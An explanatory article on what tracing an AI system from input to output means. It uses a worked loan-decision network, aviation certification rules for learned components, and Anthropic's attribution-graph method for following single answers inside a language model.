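# Requirements to trace AI systems from input to output, and why large learned models conflict with them

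## What it means to trace an AI system from input to output

An AI system is traceable if someone can start from one of its results and work back to where that result came from. Software engineers wanted traceability long before machine learning became common. Laws, safety standards and military policies now require it of AI systems too, but not all of them mean the same thing by it. Much of the difficulty is with large learned models, which are neural networks with billions of parameters whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. These models meet some versions of the requirement easily and others hardly at all.

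A woman who has been in her job for two years, and whose debts equal 45% of her yearly income, applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's AI system processes the application and returns a refusal, and someone asks the bank to trace that refusal. What the bank should provide depends on who is asking.

### Four things the word can mean

An engineer who must approve the system before the bank uses it wants requirements traceability, which means documented links, in both directions, between each stated requirement, the part of the system that implements it, and the test that checks it. If the bank's lending policy has a line about debt, the engineer wants to find the code that carries out that line and the test of that code. Every piece of code should also trace back to a requirement. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) collects the definitions that standards bodies use, including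 one for this backward direction, under which each element of a product should establish "its reason for existing". A table of links that is complete in both directions would satisfy the engineer, even though it would contain nothing about this applicant.

An auditor, a court or an accident investigator wants record traceability, meaning logs that show which input, model version, settings and human actions led to a given output. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the ability to reconstruct the artifacts, configurations and decisions behind a system's behaviour at a given time. For the loan, the logs must record the application as the system received it, the instructions that accompanied it, any documents the system looked up, and the name of the officer who confirmed the refusal. They must also identify the exact checkpoint, which is a saved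 version of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

Large models can meet this demand with ordinary engineering, but the tools do not meet it by default. Azarang, an independent researcher, surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software and serving models. By default, none of them ties the whole configuration (model version, instructions, tool definitions, retrieval and runtime settings) to a digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents that changes whenever the contents change. Of the 27 platforms that serve models and agents, 16 number their versions, but they use labels that someone can later reassign. The survey covers only what the documentation describes, and it does not suggest that a determined bank would be unable to keep such records itself.

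The applicant wants causal traceability, which is an account, in terms a person can use, of how features of her input produced the output inside the model. She wants to know, for example, whether the decision was due to her debt or her short time in the job. Credit law in some countries requires the lender to give her reasons. A developer looking for a fault wants the same kind of account in more detail. Both need the account to be true of the model as well as plausible. As a rough test, changing the feature that the account names should change the output.

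Data provenance is knowledge of which training data went into a model and, where possible, which of that data shaped a given output. A regulator who suspects that the bank's refusals reproduce old discrimination would ask for it, and so would a former customer whose file the bank should have deleted. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 95 publications on data provenance in *Tracing the Data Trail*. They explain that training moves the content of the data into the parameters, which carry no link back to it. A list of datasets would show which data went into a model, but the large developers keep even that secret for their flagship models.

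One working tool, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), searches trillions of training tokens (words or pieces of words) for passages that match a model's output word for word. A match shows that a text was in the training data, which is weaker than showing that the text produced the output. Small changes in wording can also hide a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code whose variables had been renamed, a change that doesn't affect what the code does. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but badly on stretches of more than 15, because every new name broke the matching passage in two.

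Not everyone would call all four traceability. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) limits the term to reconstructing how a pipeline used its data, and leaves the question of why a model decided as it did to "explainability". *Outlining Traceability* (2021), a study of AI principles and policy documents from around the world, uses a much broader definition that covers how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behaviour. A supplier who promises traceability only in the narrow sense has not promised to explain the decision to the applicant.

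### The policy term and its 2019 definition

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) is the reference point in European policy. It sets out seven requirements for trustworthy AI and places traceability under transparency. The High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote the guidelines, dated 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a December 2018 draft.

PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on research ethics and data law, restates the definition as a duty to document. Developers should document "to the best possible standard" the datasets and processes that yield a system's decision, including the gathering and labelling of data and the algorithms. They should also document the decisions themselves. The stated purpose is to find out why a decision was wrong and prevent future mistakes.

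That covers record traceability and data provenance, but not links from requirements to parts. The group used "trace" in the more demanding causal sense in the adjacent passage on explainability, where it wanted human beings to be able to understand and trace a system's decisions. It admitted there that a more explainable system might be less accurate, but gave no such warning about the documentation duty.

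In July 2020 the group turned the guidelines into a checklist for self-assessment. Colantonio, in *Traceability*, summarises the checklist's concept of traceability as complete and clear documentation of the data, processes, artefacts and actors throughout a model's life. Colantonio includes monitoring after release, since a system in use encounters cases that its training data did not cover. The guidelines and checklist were both voluntary, but the logging duties in the EU's AI Act later made part of traceability a legal requirement.

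The 2019 wording is based on the assumption that good enough documentation of the data, process and algorithm will let somebody identify why a decision was wrong. This is a fair assumption for software made of written rules.

### A written rule and a very small network

Suppose the bank's system applies a single rule, refusing any applicant whose debt exceeds 40% of income. The applicant's debt is 45%, so the system refuses. The same rule is the bank's policy, the system's code and the reason for the refusal. The bank can test it with two applicants, one with debt just under 40% of income and one just over. If the bank keeps the application and the version of the rule it used, an auditor can repeat the decision by hand, with no training data to examine.

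Now suppose that the bank has trained a network on its past loans, the smallest one that still shows the problem. It takes two inputs: *d*, debt as a fraction of income, and *j*, years in the current job divided by ten. For this applicant *d* = 0.45 and *j* = 0.2. Between input and output sit two hidden units, each of which multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero:

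- h₁ = max(0, 2*d* − *j* + 0.1) = 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8
- h₂ = max(0, −*d* + 3*j* + 0.2) = −0.45 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.35
- score = 1.5h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.3 = 1.2 − 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.2

The system refuses when the score is above zero, so it refuses the applicant. That is the whole computation. Anyone can check it, but it does not contain the sentence she wants.

A person can work out the sentence for a model this small. While both units are above zero, substitution gives a single rule, which is to refuse when 5*d* − 7.5*j* exceeds 0.55. The debt limit therefore rises with time in the job, from 26% of income after one year to 41% after two and 56% after three. So the applicant could have had the loan with debts of 40%, or with the same debts and another year in her job. "Too much debt" and "too short a time in the job" are both true reasons, and choosing between them requires deciding which comparison matters,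 which the arithmetic does not settle.

The formula also applies only to some inputs. When *d* is larger than 3*j* + 0.2, the second unit drops to zero and the rule changes to "refuse when 3*d* − 1.5*j* exceeds 0.15". Two units can be on or off in four combinations, each with its own formula. A thousand units have 2^1,000 combinations, a number with more than 300 digits. Most never occur in practice, but those that do are still too many to write out as rules.

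### How a large model produces an answer

A large language model repeats these operations on a much larger scale. Software first splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes the standard structure, in which each layer has an attention part that carries information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part works like the small network above, but with thousands of hidden units, called neurons, instead of two.

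After the last layer, one more multiplication yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the only candidates were "refuse" with a score of 0.2 and "approve" with a score of 0, the probabilities would be 55% and 45%. The software then samples a token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and going down the list, adding up probabilities until the total passes that number. For the same applicant and the same model, a draw of 0.30 gives "refuse" and a draw of 0.80 gives "approve". The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

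A record meant to reproduce the refusal therefore has to include the random draws, or a setting that always picks the most probable token. Even that may not be enough. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author draft, attributes the limit on exact replay to the serving software rather than the random seed. Servers process many users' requests in one batch, and unless the software computes identical numbers for a request regardless of what else is in the batch, tiny differences can change which token is chosen.

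### A complete record that a person cannot use

The small network has six weights, and running it once takes six multiplications and six additions, or two operations per weight. The same rule of thumb holds for large models: roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters that writes a 500-token letter of refusal performs about

2 × 70,000,000,000 × 500 = 70 trillion operations.

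Reading the application adds more steps at the same rate, while some designs need fewer because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The bank could record the result of every step. At two bytes per result, the record for the letter would fill 140 terabytes. FineWeb, a training dataset of up to 15 trillion tokens, takes up 44 terabytes, according to Hohensinner and colleagues. Nobody would store this record, because anyone with the weights, the input and the draws can recompute the steps, within the limits of replay just described.

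It is therefore wrong to call a large model untraceable without saying in which sense. Its arithmetic is far easier to inspect than a loan officer's thinking, but it lacks a trace that a person can use. Such a trace would be short enough to read, use terms that correspond to things like debts, jobs and policies, and accurately describe what the model computed. Large models lack such a trace for three main reasons.

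No part of the model exists to meet a requirement. In the small network, the second unit multiplies *j* by 3, but nothing in the lending policy calls for that number. Training starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts each one to reduce the error on past loans, and this weight was 3 when training ended. The bank can still link a requirement to the whole network and to a test of it, but it cannot fill in the engineer's table, which links requirements to parts.

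A single unit also responds to many different things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts findings from ResNet50, an image classifier, in which one neuron fired strongly for both lipstick and wild boars, and another for clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron in a language model that may respond to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context.

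The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons. Two neurons can hold three features if the features are represented by directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. To read a feature, one measures how far the two neurons' combined activity points in its direction. When only one feature is active, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. The scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together, because when two do, each reads only 0.5. The activity of either neuron alone reflects a mixture of features.

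This obstacle is partial. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that neurons with a single purpose occur in the same layers as mixed ones, possibly for the most frequent or important features. Researchers can also train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activity of many neurons as a longer list of features. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), these features are much easier to interpret than neurons, which suggests that part of the difficulty came from studying the wrong units. But the method takes substantial resources on the largest models, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that overlapping features interfere with one another, which makes the effect of changing one hard to predict. A network may also contain concepts that people have no words for, according to *Understanding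 AI from the Inside* (2026). Attribution graphs, which chart the path from a prompt to a single answer, build on this work.

The remaining reason is that behaviour is spread over many weights. The 5 in the small network's formula, which sets how heavily debt counts, is the sum of 2 × 1.5 through the first unit and 1 × 2 through the second, so it depends on four weights. Both units also process time in the job. In a large model, the influence of one input may pass through a great many neurons in dozens of layers.

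Many AI systems are now agents, programs in which a model makes a series of calls, looks things up and uses other software before producing a decision. These steps are easy to log, and a bank might hope to trace only them and not the inside of the model. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, warns that such a log can record what happened without showing whether the evidence supported the claim.

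Mahale shows how much the two can differ, using an invented chain of four steps. One lookup matters most, a later tool call follows the lookup nine times in ten, and the other two steps have no connection to the outcome. To measure a step's effect, Mahale redraws that step and reruns everything after it with new random draws. The opening step, which has no effect on the outcome, then scores exactly the same as the decisive lookup, because the rerun redraws the lookup too. If the later steps keep their original random draws, the two unconnected steps correctly score zero. But in about one run in ten the decisive lookup also scores exactly zero, because its direct and indirect effects cancel. If the log omits the random draws, a reader cannot distinguish the two kinds of zero. This is a mathematical result for a toy example, and Mahale did not test it on a live system, but a bank's real chain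 of steps is unlikely to be easier to trace.

### Locked models and models that keep learning

The model described so far is locked, meaning that its weights do not change while it is in use. Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish training data, which change a model's weights, from the text that users send, which does not. Processing the applicant's file therefore leaves the weights unchanged. A locked model can still take account of what a user wrote earlier in a conversation, because the software feeds the earlier text in again with each request.

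A system learns after deployment when data from its use change its weights, either continuously or in frequent updates. This is useful to a lender because its customers and the economy change. Suppose the bank retrains its small network each night on the latest repayments, and one night a single weight in the score moves from −2 to −2.6. The applicant's score becomes 1.2 − 0.91 − 0.3 = −0.01, so the bank would now accept her, although it refused her the day before. The debt limits also move, from 26, 41 and 56% to about 29, 45 and 62%. If an examiner measured the limits before release, those measurements no longer describe the network in use.

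This breaks what Azarang calls evidence continuity, the requirement that evidence for releasing a system come from the configuration being released, not a predecessor. The requirement is violated whenever someone reuses an evaluation after a change it did not cover. Evidence from before release still has some value, since a model one small update away probably behaves much like the one the examiner tested. But this relies on an assumption about the update process, and small changes add up over many nights.

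Continual retraining disrupts record traceability less than the other senses of traceability. If the bank keeps every checkpoint and records which one made each decision, an auditor can still reconstruct a past refusal, though this requires more storage. Each new checkpoint needs a new causal account, and any test that ties the network to a requirement must be repeated. The data whose provenance must be traced also keeps changing, because the training set now grows with use and includes repayment records that exist only because earlier versions of the network approved those loans.

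Even when a system's weights are locked, its instructions, document store and tools can change. A supplier can also put a new checkpoint under an old name. Azarang cites an examination of nine companies that offer their own models and seven that host models. It found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model being served was the one in the documentation. A bank that rents its model from such a provider may believe the model is locked but have no way to check.

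## Aircraft software, where every part must trace to a requirement

Aviation engineers already use the two-way table that the engineer at the bank wanted. For software on civil aircraft, they normally follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American body RTCA that its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes as ED-12C. Developers must connect what the software does to documented requirements and show by testing that it satisfies each one, according to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. The amount of evidence they need depends on the software's level, which ranges from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety.

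### One requirement on its way down

In an invented example, the system requirement is that an aircraft must warn its crew of traffic on a collision course. Nobody can program that directly, so engineers refine it into a high-level requirement that the software must raise a warning when another aircraft is less than 30 seconds away and less than 300 metres above or below.

DO-178C defines low-level requirements as those from which a programmer can write the source code "without further information". Here, they specify each step: divide the distance by the closing speed, compare the result with 30 seconds, compare the difference in altitude with 300, and raise the warning if both are smaller. Another low-level requirement covers traffic that is not getting closer, for which the division makes no sense.

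The links can be very simple. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes a typical one as a comment above a function that gives the number of the requirement. An engineer types it in by hand, and it proves nothing. It is useful because somebody had to think about why the code is there, and because it makes gaps visible. A requirement with no linked code is often one that the team forgot to implement, and code with no linked requirement may be superfluous or do something that nobody wanted. The team can work in any order, even writing all the code before adding any links, as long as the finished set is coherent.

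Testers also derive their test cases from the requirements. Traffic that is 3,000 metres away, closing at 120 metres per second, with an altitude difference of 100 metres, must trigger the warning because it is 25 seconds away. At the same speed and altitude difference, traffic 4,200 metres away must not trigger it, because it is 35 seconds away. Traffic that is 25 seconds away but 600 metres higher must not trigger it either.

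While these tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they reach, a process called structural coverage analysis. Suppose a programmer added a line that silences the warning whenever the landing gear is down. No requirement mentions the landing gear, so no test lowers it and the line never runs. The coverage report shows the gap, and the team has to add a missing test, add a missing requirement or delete the line. At level C the tests must reach every statement. At level B they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The three tests above meet the level A requirement for the two comparisons.

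### Where a neural network breaks the chain

The example assumed that the software was given the other aircraft's position. If that aircraft has no transponder to report its position, a camera may have to find it, and the Swiss company Daedalean has developed a neural network for this. The high-level requirement, to detect other aircraft in the picture out to some distance, is still easy to write. But an aircraft several kilometres away is a few grey pixels against a cloud or a field, and nobody can tell a programmer which arrangements of pixels count as an aircraft.

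Aravantinos and Diehl argue that low-level requirements will generally be missing wherever a network is worth using. If engineers could split the task into pieces precise enough to program, they would program them. They use networks when such attempts have failed or done worse, as in computer vision, where networks overtook decades of hand-built methods. The requirements are missing because of the task itself, so a better-designed network would not supply them.

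Aravantinos and Diehl reject the alternative of having software automatically link each weight to the training images that influenced it most, because a reviewer who cannot tell what a neuron is for learns nothing from the link. Researchers can interpret more of a network now than they could in 2018, but a feature they identify and label after training is still not a requirement that someone stated beforehand.

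Structural coverage fails in a less obvious way, since it produces an excellent result. Training changes numbers in memory and leaves the code alone. The bank's two-unit network from the previous section shows what follows. Three applicants are enough to run all its code and to switch each hidden unit both on and off:

- the original applicant, with debts of 45% of income and two years in the job, whom the network refuses;
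- one with debts of 10% and five years in the job, whom it accepts;
- one with debts of 90% and one year in the job, whom it refuses.

Reversing the signs of the two weights in the score changes 1.5h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.3 to −1.5h₁ + 2h₂ − 0.3. The network then accepts the first and third applicants and refuses the second, the opposite of what it did before. The coverage report stays the same because the code is the same. A vision network has far more weights, but its code consists of a few loops of multiplication and addition. A single photograph runs nearly all of that code, and coverage would be just as high if the weights were random.

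A joint industry committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, published a statement of concerns in 2021. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, summarises the statement: the machine develops the low-level design, which "is not directly traceable to functional needs".

### Substitutes for the missing links

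Aravantinos and Diehl's proposal is to keep the chain and replace the links that no longer work.

| Conventional software | Software with a neural network |
|---|---|
| System and high-level requirements | The same |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | Hand-written code that runs the network, plus the weights |
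| Tests of high-level requirements | Test data, on which nobody expects a perfect score |
| Tests of low-level requirements | None |

The learning configuration is everything else that affects training, such as the formula for measuring errors, the random seeds, and the software and hardware versions. The second row is based on the idea that low-level requirements contain whatever a programmer needs to write the code. In machine learning, a training program produces the model, so the equivalent is whatever that program needs.

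Linking the data to the requirements remains a problem. If a car's software must recognise obstacles in towns, every picture in the training set shows a town and traces to the same sentence, so the link doesn't justify any particular picture. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add a document, the domain coverage model, which divides "town" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each picture traces to one of these parts. The division is too coarse to be useful if too many pictures fall under one part, and too fine for the data to cover if hardly any do.

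For the network itself, they propose tracing the engineers' decisions. Developers design a network by repeatedly trying changes and measuring the results, so each version should link to the previous one and to a score that shows an improvement. They concede that a developer could cheat by delivering only the final version and claiming it was the first attempt. Requiring everyone to start from an approved simple network and add one layer at a time would prevent that, but some networks only become good after several additions that don't help.

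SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl appended the anonymous reviews to it. One reviewer found the paper immature, with half a page on each main idea and no evaluation. Another liked the record of versions and scores but objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its high-level requirements. That objection is right, and it applies beyond this paper. A link from a requirement to a picture shows why the picture is in the training set, but not what the network learned from it.

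### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean worked on a fuller replacement, which they called learning assurance, in two joint projects between 2019 and 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) sets out the process and applies it to Daedalean's traffic detector. The report does not bind EASA to approve anything.

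Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance has a second dip for data and training, which turns the V into a W:

1. Engineers assign requirements to the learned component, as they would to any other.
2. They collect, label and process data to fit those requirements, and divide it into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
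3. Before training, they choose the measures of performance, the candidate designs, the way to select among them, and the computers and software to use.
4. They train and validate repeatedly until they have a single best model.
5. They evaluate that model on the test data, to estimate how it will do on new inputs and to find where it fails. The failures go into the safety assessment.
6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and check it again there, for speed and memory use as well as accuracy.
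7. They verify independently that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data matched the requirements, and then verify the requirements of the whole system.

The data requirements depend on the operational design domain, the conditions for which developers design the system. For a traffic detector, these might be daylight, good visibility and a certain range of heights. The data must be complete, with every relevant condition present, and representative, with conditions in realistic proportions. The number of pictures needed for completeness grows quickly. Five kinds of background, four positions of the sun, six types of aircraft and five bands of distance make 600 combinations, so a hundred pictures of each makes 60,000. Adding four kinds of weather raises that to 240,000.

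Evidence that a model generalises, meaning that it performs well on inputs it has not seen, is statistical. If a detector makes no mistakes on 3,000 pictures drawn at random from the domain, its error rate is below about one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million pictures without a mistake. Successive frames of one video do not count as separate draws, because they are nearly the same picture.

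Keeping the datasets separate also matters when a team chooses between models. Suppose twenty networks each find 95% of aircraft, and a team tests them all on the same 1,000 pictures. Chance alone spreads the scores by about 0.7 percentage points in either direction, so if the networks' mistakes are independent, the best of the twenty will typically score above 96%. Reporting that score would overstate the chosen network's performance. Cima and colleagues accept that a team may sometimes evaluate several models on the test data, but only under careful control, because otherwise the guarantee no longer holds.

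The second check is done on the aircraft's computer because converting a model to run there can change its answers. Engineers often shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely. When the bank retrained its network overnight, for example, one weight moved to −2.6 and the applicant's score was −0.01, an acceptance. Rounding that weight to −2.5 would raise the score to 0.025, a refusal.

All of this evidence applies only inside the operational design domain, so Cima and colleagues consider it essential to monitor the system in flight and detect inputs unlike those in the development data. DO-178C software also meets unforeseen conditions, but an engineer can read the rule and work out how the software will behave. With a network, the sensible course is to detect unfamiliar inputs and stop relying on its output.

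EASA has since managed a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, on how to meet these demands in practice. With funding from the EU's Horizon Europe programme, a consortium of Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis spent two years looking for what EASA calls "concrete means of compliance". EASA still needs to find those means, so it has a framework but not yet a settled method for complying with it.

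### What a proof can restore

For some networks, engineers can use formal verification, which gives stronger assurance than statistics. It means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a given range.

Suppose the bank requires that its two-unit network never refuse anyone with debts of at most 20% of income and at least a year in the job. In the earlier notation, *d* is at most 0.2 and *j* at least 0.1. For all such applicants the second unit, −*d* + 3*j* + 0.2, is at least 0.3, so it is always on, which leaves two cases:

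- If the first unit is on, the score is 5*d* − 7.5*j* − 0.55, which is at most 1 − 0.75 − 0.55 = −0.3.
- If the first unit is off, the score is −2h₂ − 0.3, which is at most −0.9.

The score is below zero either way, so the network meets the requirement for every such applicant, including those nobody tested. Reversing the signs of the weights would break this proof, although it did not change the coverage report.

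Larger networks have too many cases to check one by one. Verification tools rule out most of them, just as the calculation ruled out the cases in which the second unit switches off. The best-known example from aviation is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice is stored in very large tables, and researchers trained a set of small networks to replace them. They then used an automatic prover to check properties of those networks. One such property is that a network never advises that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

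That is a real link between a requirement and a learned function. It depends on the network being small and on the requirement being written in terms of the network's inputs, and faster computers will not help with the second condition. The ACAS Xu networks take a handful of inputs such as distance, angle and speed, so an engineer can write the requirement in those terms. The traffic detector's inputs are pixels. To prove that it finds every aircraft, someone would first have to define, in pixels, what it means for a picture to contain an aircraft, and anyone who could do that could have written the low-level requirements. A tool can try to prove narrower properties of a camera network, for example that changing each pixel of a given photograph by at most 1% leaves the answer the same. Such a proof is useful evidence of robustness, but it does not show that the network finds every aircraft.

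*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) is the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024. It reviews the available verification methods but finds that it is still uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Whether learning assurance is still traceability

Traceability is possible at the top of the chain, where an engineer can follow a requirement to the network that implements it, the data chosen for it and the test results, and back again. Data provenance goes beyond what DO-178C requires, because conventional software had no training data. Configuration records can tie a particular set of weights to the dataset and settings that produced it.

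Below the level of the whole network, the links let an assessor find out why a picture was used to train the weights, but not what a particular weight is for. This matters most for behaviour that no requirement called for, which the backward links and coverage analysis exist to catch. In the conventional example, the forgotten line about the landing gear showed up because no test reached it. A traffic detector might learn to ignore anything near a smear that was on the lens in many training pictures. No part of the code corresponds to that behaviour, so no tool can report it as untested. The team will find it only if the test data happens to include aircraft near a smear, or if someone suspects it and looks.

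Learning assurance keeps requirements traceability for the component as a whole but gives up the part that detected unwanted functions. Performance evidence has to fill the gap. In their presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That may be a good basis for approving a system, and a network with strong test results could be safer than hand-written software with perfect trace links. But it is a different kind of assurance, and a buyer who reads "traceable" in the DO-178C sense would expect more than learning assurance provides.

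### What the new rules cover, and what they postpone

The industry standard now being drafted, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, compensates for the weaker evidence by restricting the use of learned components. The August 2025 draft allows them only up to level C, where a failure would have major effects but not hazardous or catastrophic ones. Developers must still carry out the usual hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the result is level A or B. The draft also covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and only models that do not adapt in service.

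The committee has been slow to agree. The first ballot at SAE International, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The target for publication at the time was June 2026, but the standard missed that date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from that month, lists ED-324 as still under development, and the responsible working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

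EASA is writing public rules in parallel. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025 and contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents it as a response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that it covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning (from data without right answers attached), and addresses AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It applies to AI that assists a person (Level 1 on EASA's scale) or works in a team with one (Level 2). These levels describe the human's role and are unrelated to levels A to E.

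In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the evidence that AI assurance involves. Applicants define requirements, verify and validate the system, test its robustness, monitor its performance, control its configuration, and connect all of this to the safety assessment. They also control how they collect, select and label data, and whether it is representative. The list includes no link between a requirement and a part of the model. EASA also acknowledges that a learned system's behaviour may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from level to level.

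None of this is binding yet. Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will then apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Until the rules exist, regulators can set special conditions case by case, which are extra requirements for designs that existing rules do not adequately cover. EASA was already using its draft guidance this way in 2023. UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* likewise starts from the premise that the specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover such systems.

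The first issue of ED-324 excludes systems that learn in service, and SAE International and EUROCAE give limiting risk as the reason. That risk is hard to manage under the W-shaped process because after an update in flight, as after the bank's nightly retraining, the evidence would describe an earlier model, and someone would have to repeat steps 5 to 7 before the next flight. The new data would be unlabeled and come from whatever routes the aircraft happened to fly, so nobody could verify that it was complete or representative. If each aircraft in a fleet of 200 learned from its own flights, there would soon be 200 different systems, each needing its own approval. According to the presentation, the committee considers a deployed model to be software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, a scheme that doesn't fit a model that changes by itself. Regulators of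 medical devices have tried approving a range of changes in advance, but the August 2025 draft is still limited to fixed models.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, has no set of right answers to check, and several steps of the W rely on one. Developers can still train such a system in a simulator and freeze it before flight, so it need not change in service. SAE International and EUROCAE plan to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue, and EUROCAE expects a report on the gaps by the middle of 2027. EASA (2026) already released a proposed new issue of its guidance in June, which covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and advanced automation that can run with no person present.

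EASA's framework does not yet cover generative AI, which includes large language models, but developers are already working on AI for the cockpit. In September 2026 EASA chose ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition for AI systems in aviation. One finalist, from the company Kairós Aeroespacial, helps a crew to organise information and compare options during a decision. AVweb reports that the company intends the crew to be able to trace the software's reasoning. To do that while making a decision, a pilot would need causal traceability, which a record of datasets, versions and test scores would not provide.

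## An attempt to trace single answers inside a language model

In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a detailed attempt at causal traceability in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, which charts the intermediate steps between one prompt and one token of the answer.

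### Replacing neurons with features

A chart of neurons would be hard to read because most neurons have mixed roles. A sparse autoencoder's list of features is easier to read, but it describes only what is present at one point in the model. It doesn't explain how the model's own neurons turn one set of features into the next.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a transcoder, a second network that receives the same input as a feed-forward layer and learns to produce the same output. Its features can then take over the layer's work. Each feature works much like a hidden unit in the bank's network. Training reduces the sum of two quantities:

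error in copying the layers' outputs + λ × penalty for active features.

The number λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. If it is too small, too many features are active for anyone to read, and if it is too large, the transcoder copies the layers badly. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a normalised error of 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features did better on a smaller research model with 18 layers, averaging 88 active features per token with an error of 11.5%.

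These transcoders are also "cross-layer", meaning that a feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Language models often repeat the same information through many layers, which keeps it from fading, and a separate transcoder for each layer shows every repetition as a new step. When the model had to name the country that is to Copenhagen as Croatia is to Zagreb, the layer-by-layer trace contained a path of seven steps that were all about Copenhagen, which the cross-layer trace merged.

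The shorter path is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the layer-by-layer version, features for Copenhagen and Denmark also reinforced each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph does not show. If the original model works that way, that graph misdescribes it.

### From a replacement model to a graph

Substituting the transcoder for all the feed-forward layers gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted very confidently, so the test left out the easiest cases. The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku, whose transcoder had a larger error.

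A trace of a model that gives a different answer half the time would be of little use, so the researchers correct the replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, measure the differences between the transcoder's outputs and those of the real layers, and add them back as fixed numbers. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one, and hold them fixed. On that prompt, the corrected model gives exactly the original's output. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

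With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum, and the graph records the terms of the sum. The bank's two-unit network is small enough to show a whole graph without a transcoder. For the applicant with debts of 45% of income and two years in her job, it has these connections:

| To | From debt | From time in job | From first unit | From second unit | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
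| First unit | 0.9 | −0.2 | | | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Second unit | −0.45 | 0.6 | | | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Score | | | 1.2 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

Each entry apart from the constants and totals is an edge, whose value is the sending node's value multiplied by a weight. Debt contributes 0.9 × 1.5 + (−0.45) × (−2) = 2.25 towards refusal through its two paths to the score. Time in the job contributes −1.5 and the constants −0.55, so the score is 0.2. If another applicant's data switched one of the units off, some of these edges would disappear, so the graph describes the network only for this input.

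The nodes in a language model's graph are the prompt tokens, the active features, the most likely output tokens and the error nodes, which hold the corrections. Suppose a transcoder for the bank's network contributed 1.1 to the score where the first unit actually contributes 1.2. An error node would supply the missing 0.1. The score would be correct, but nobody could trace the 0.1 further back, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

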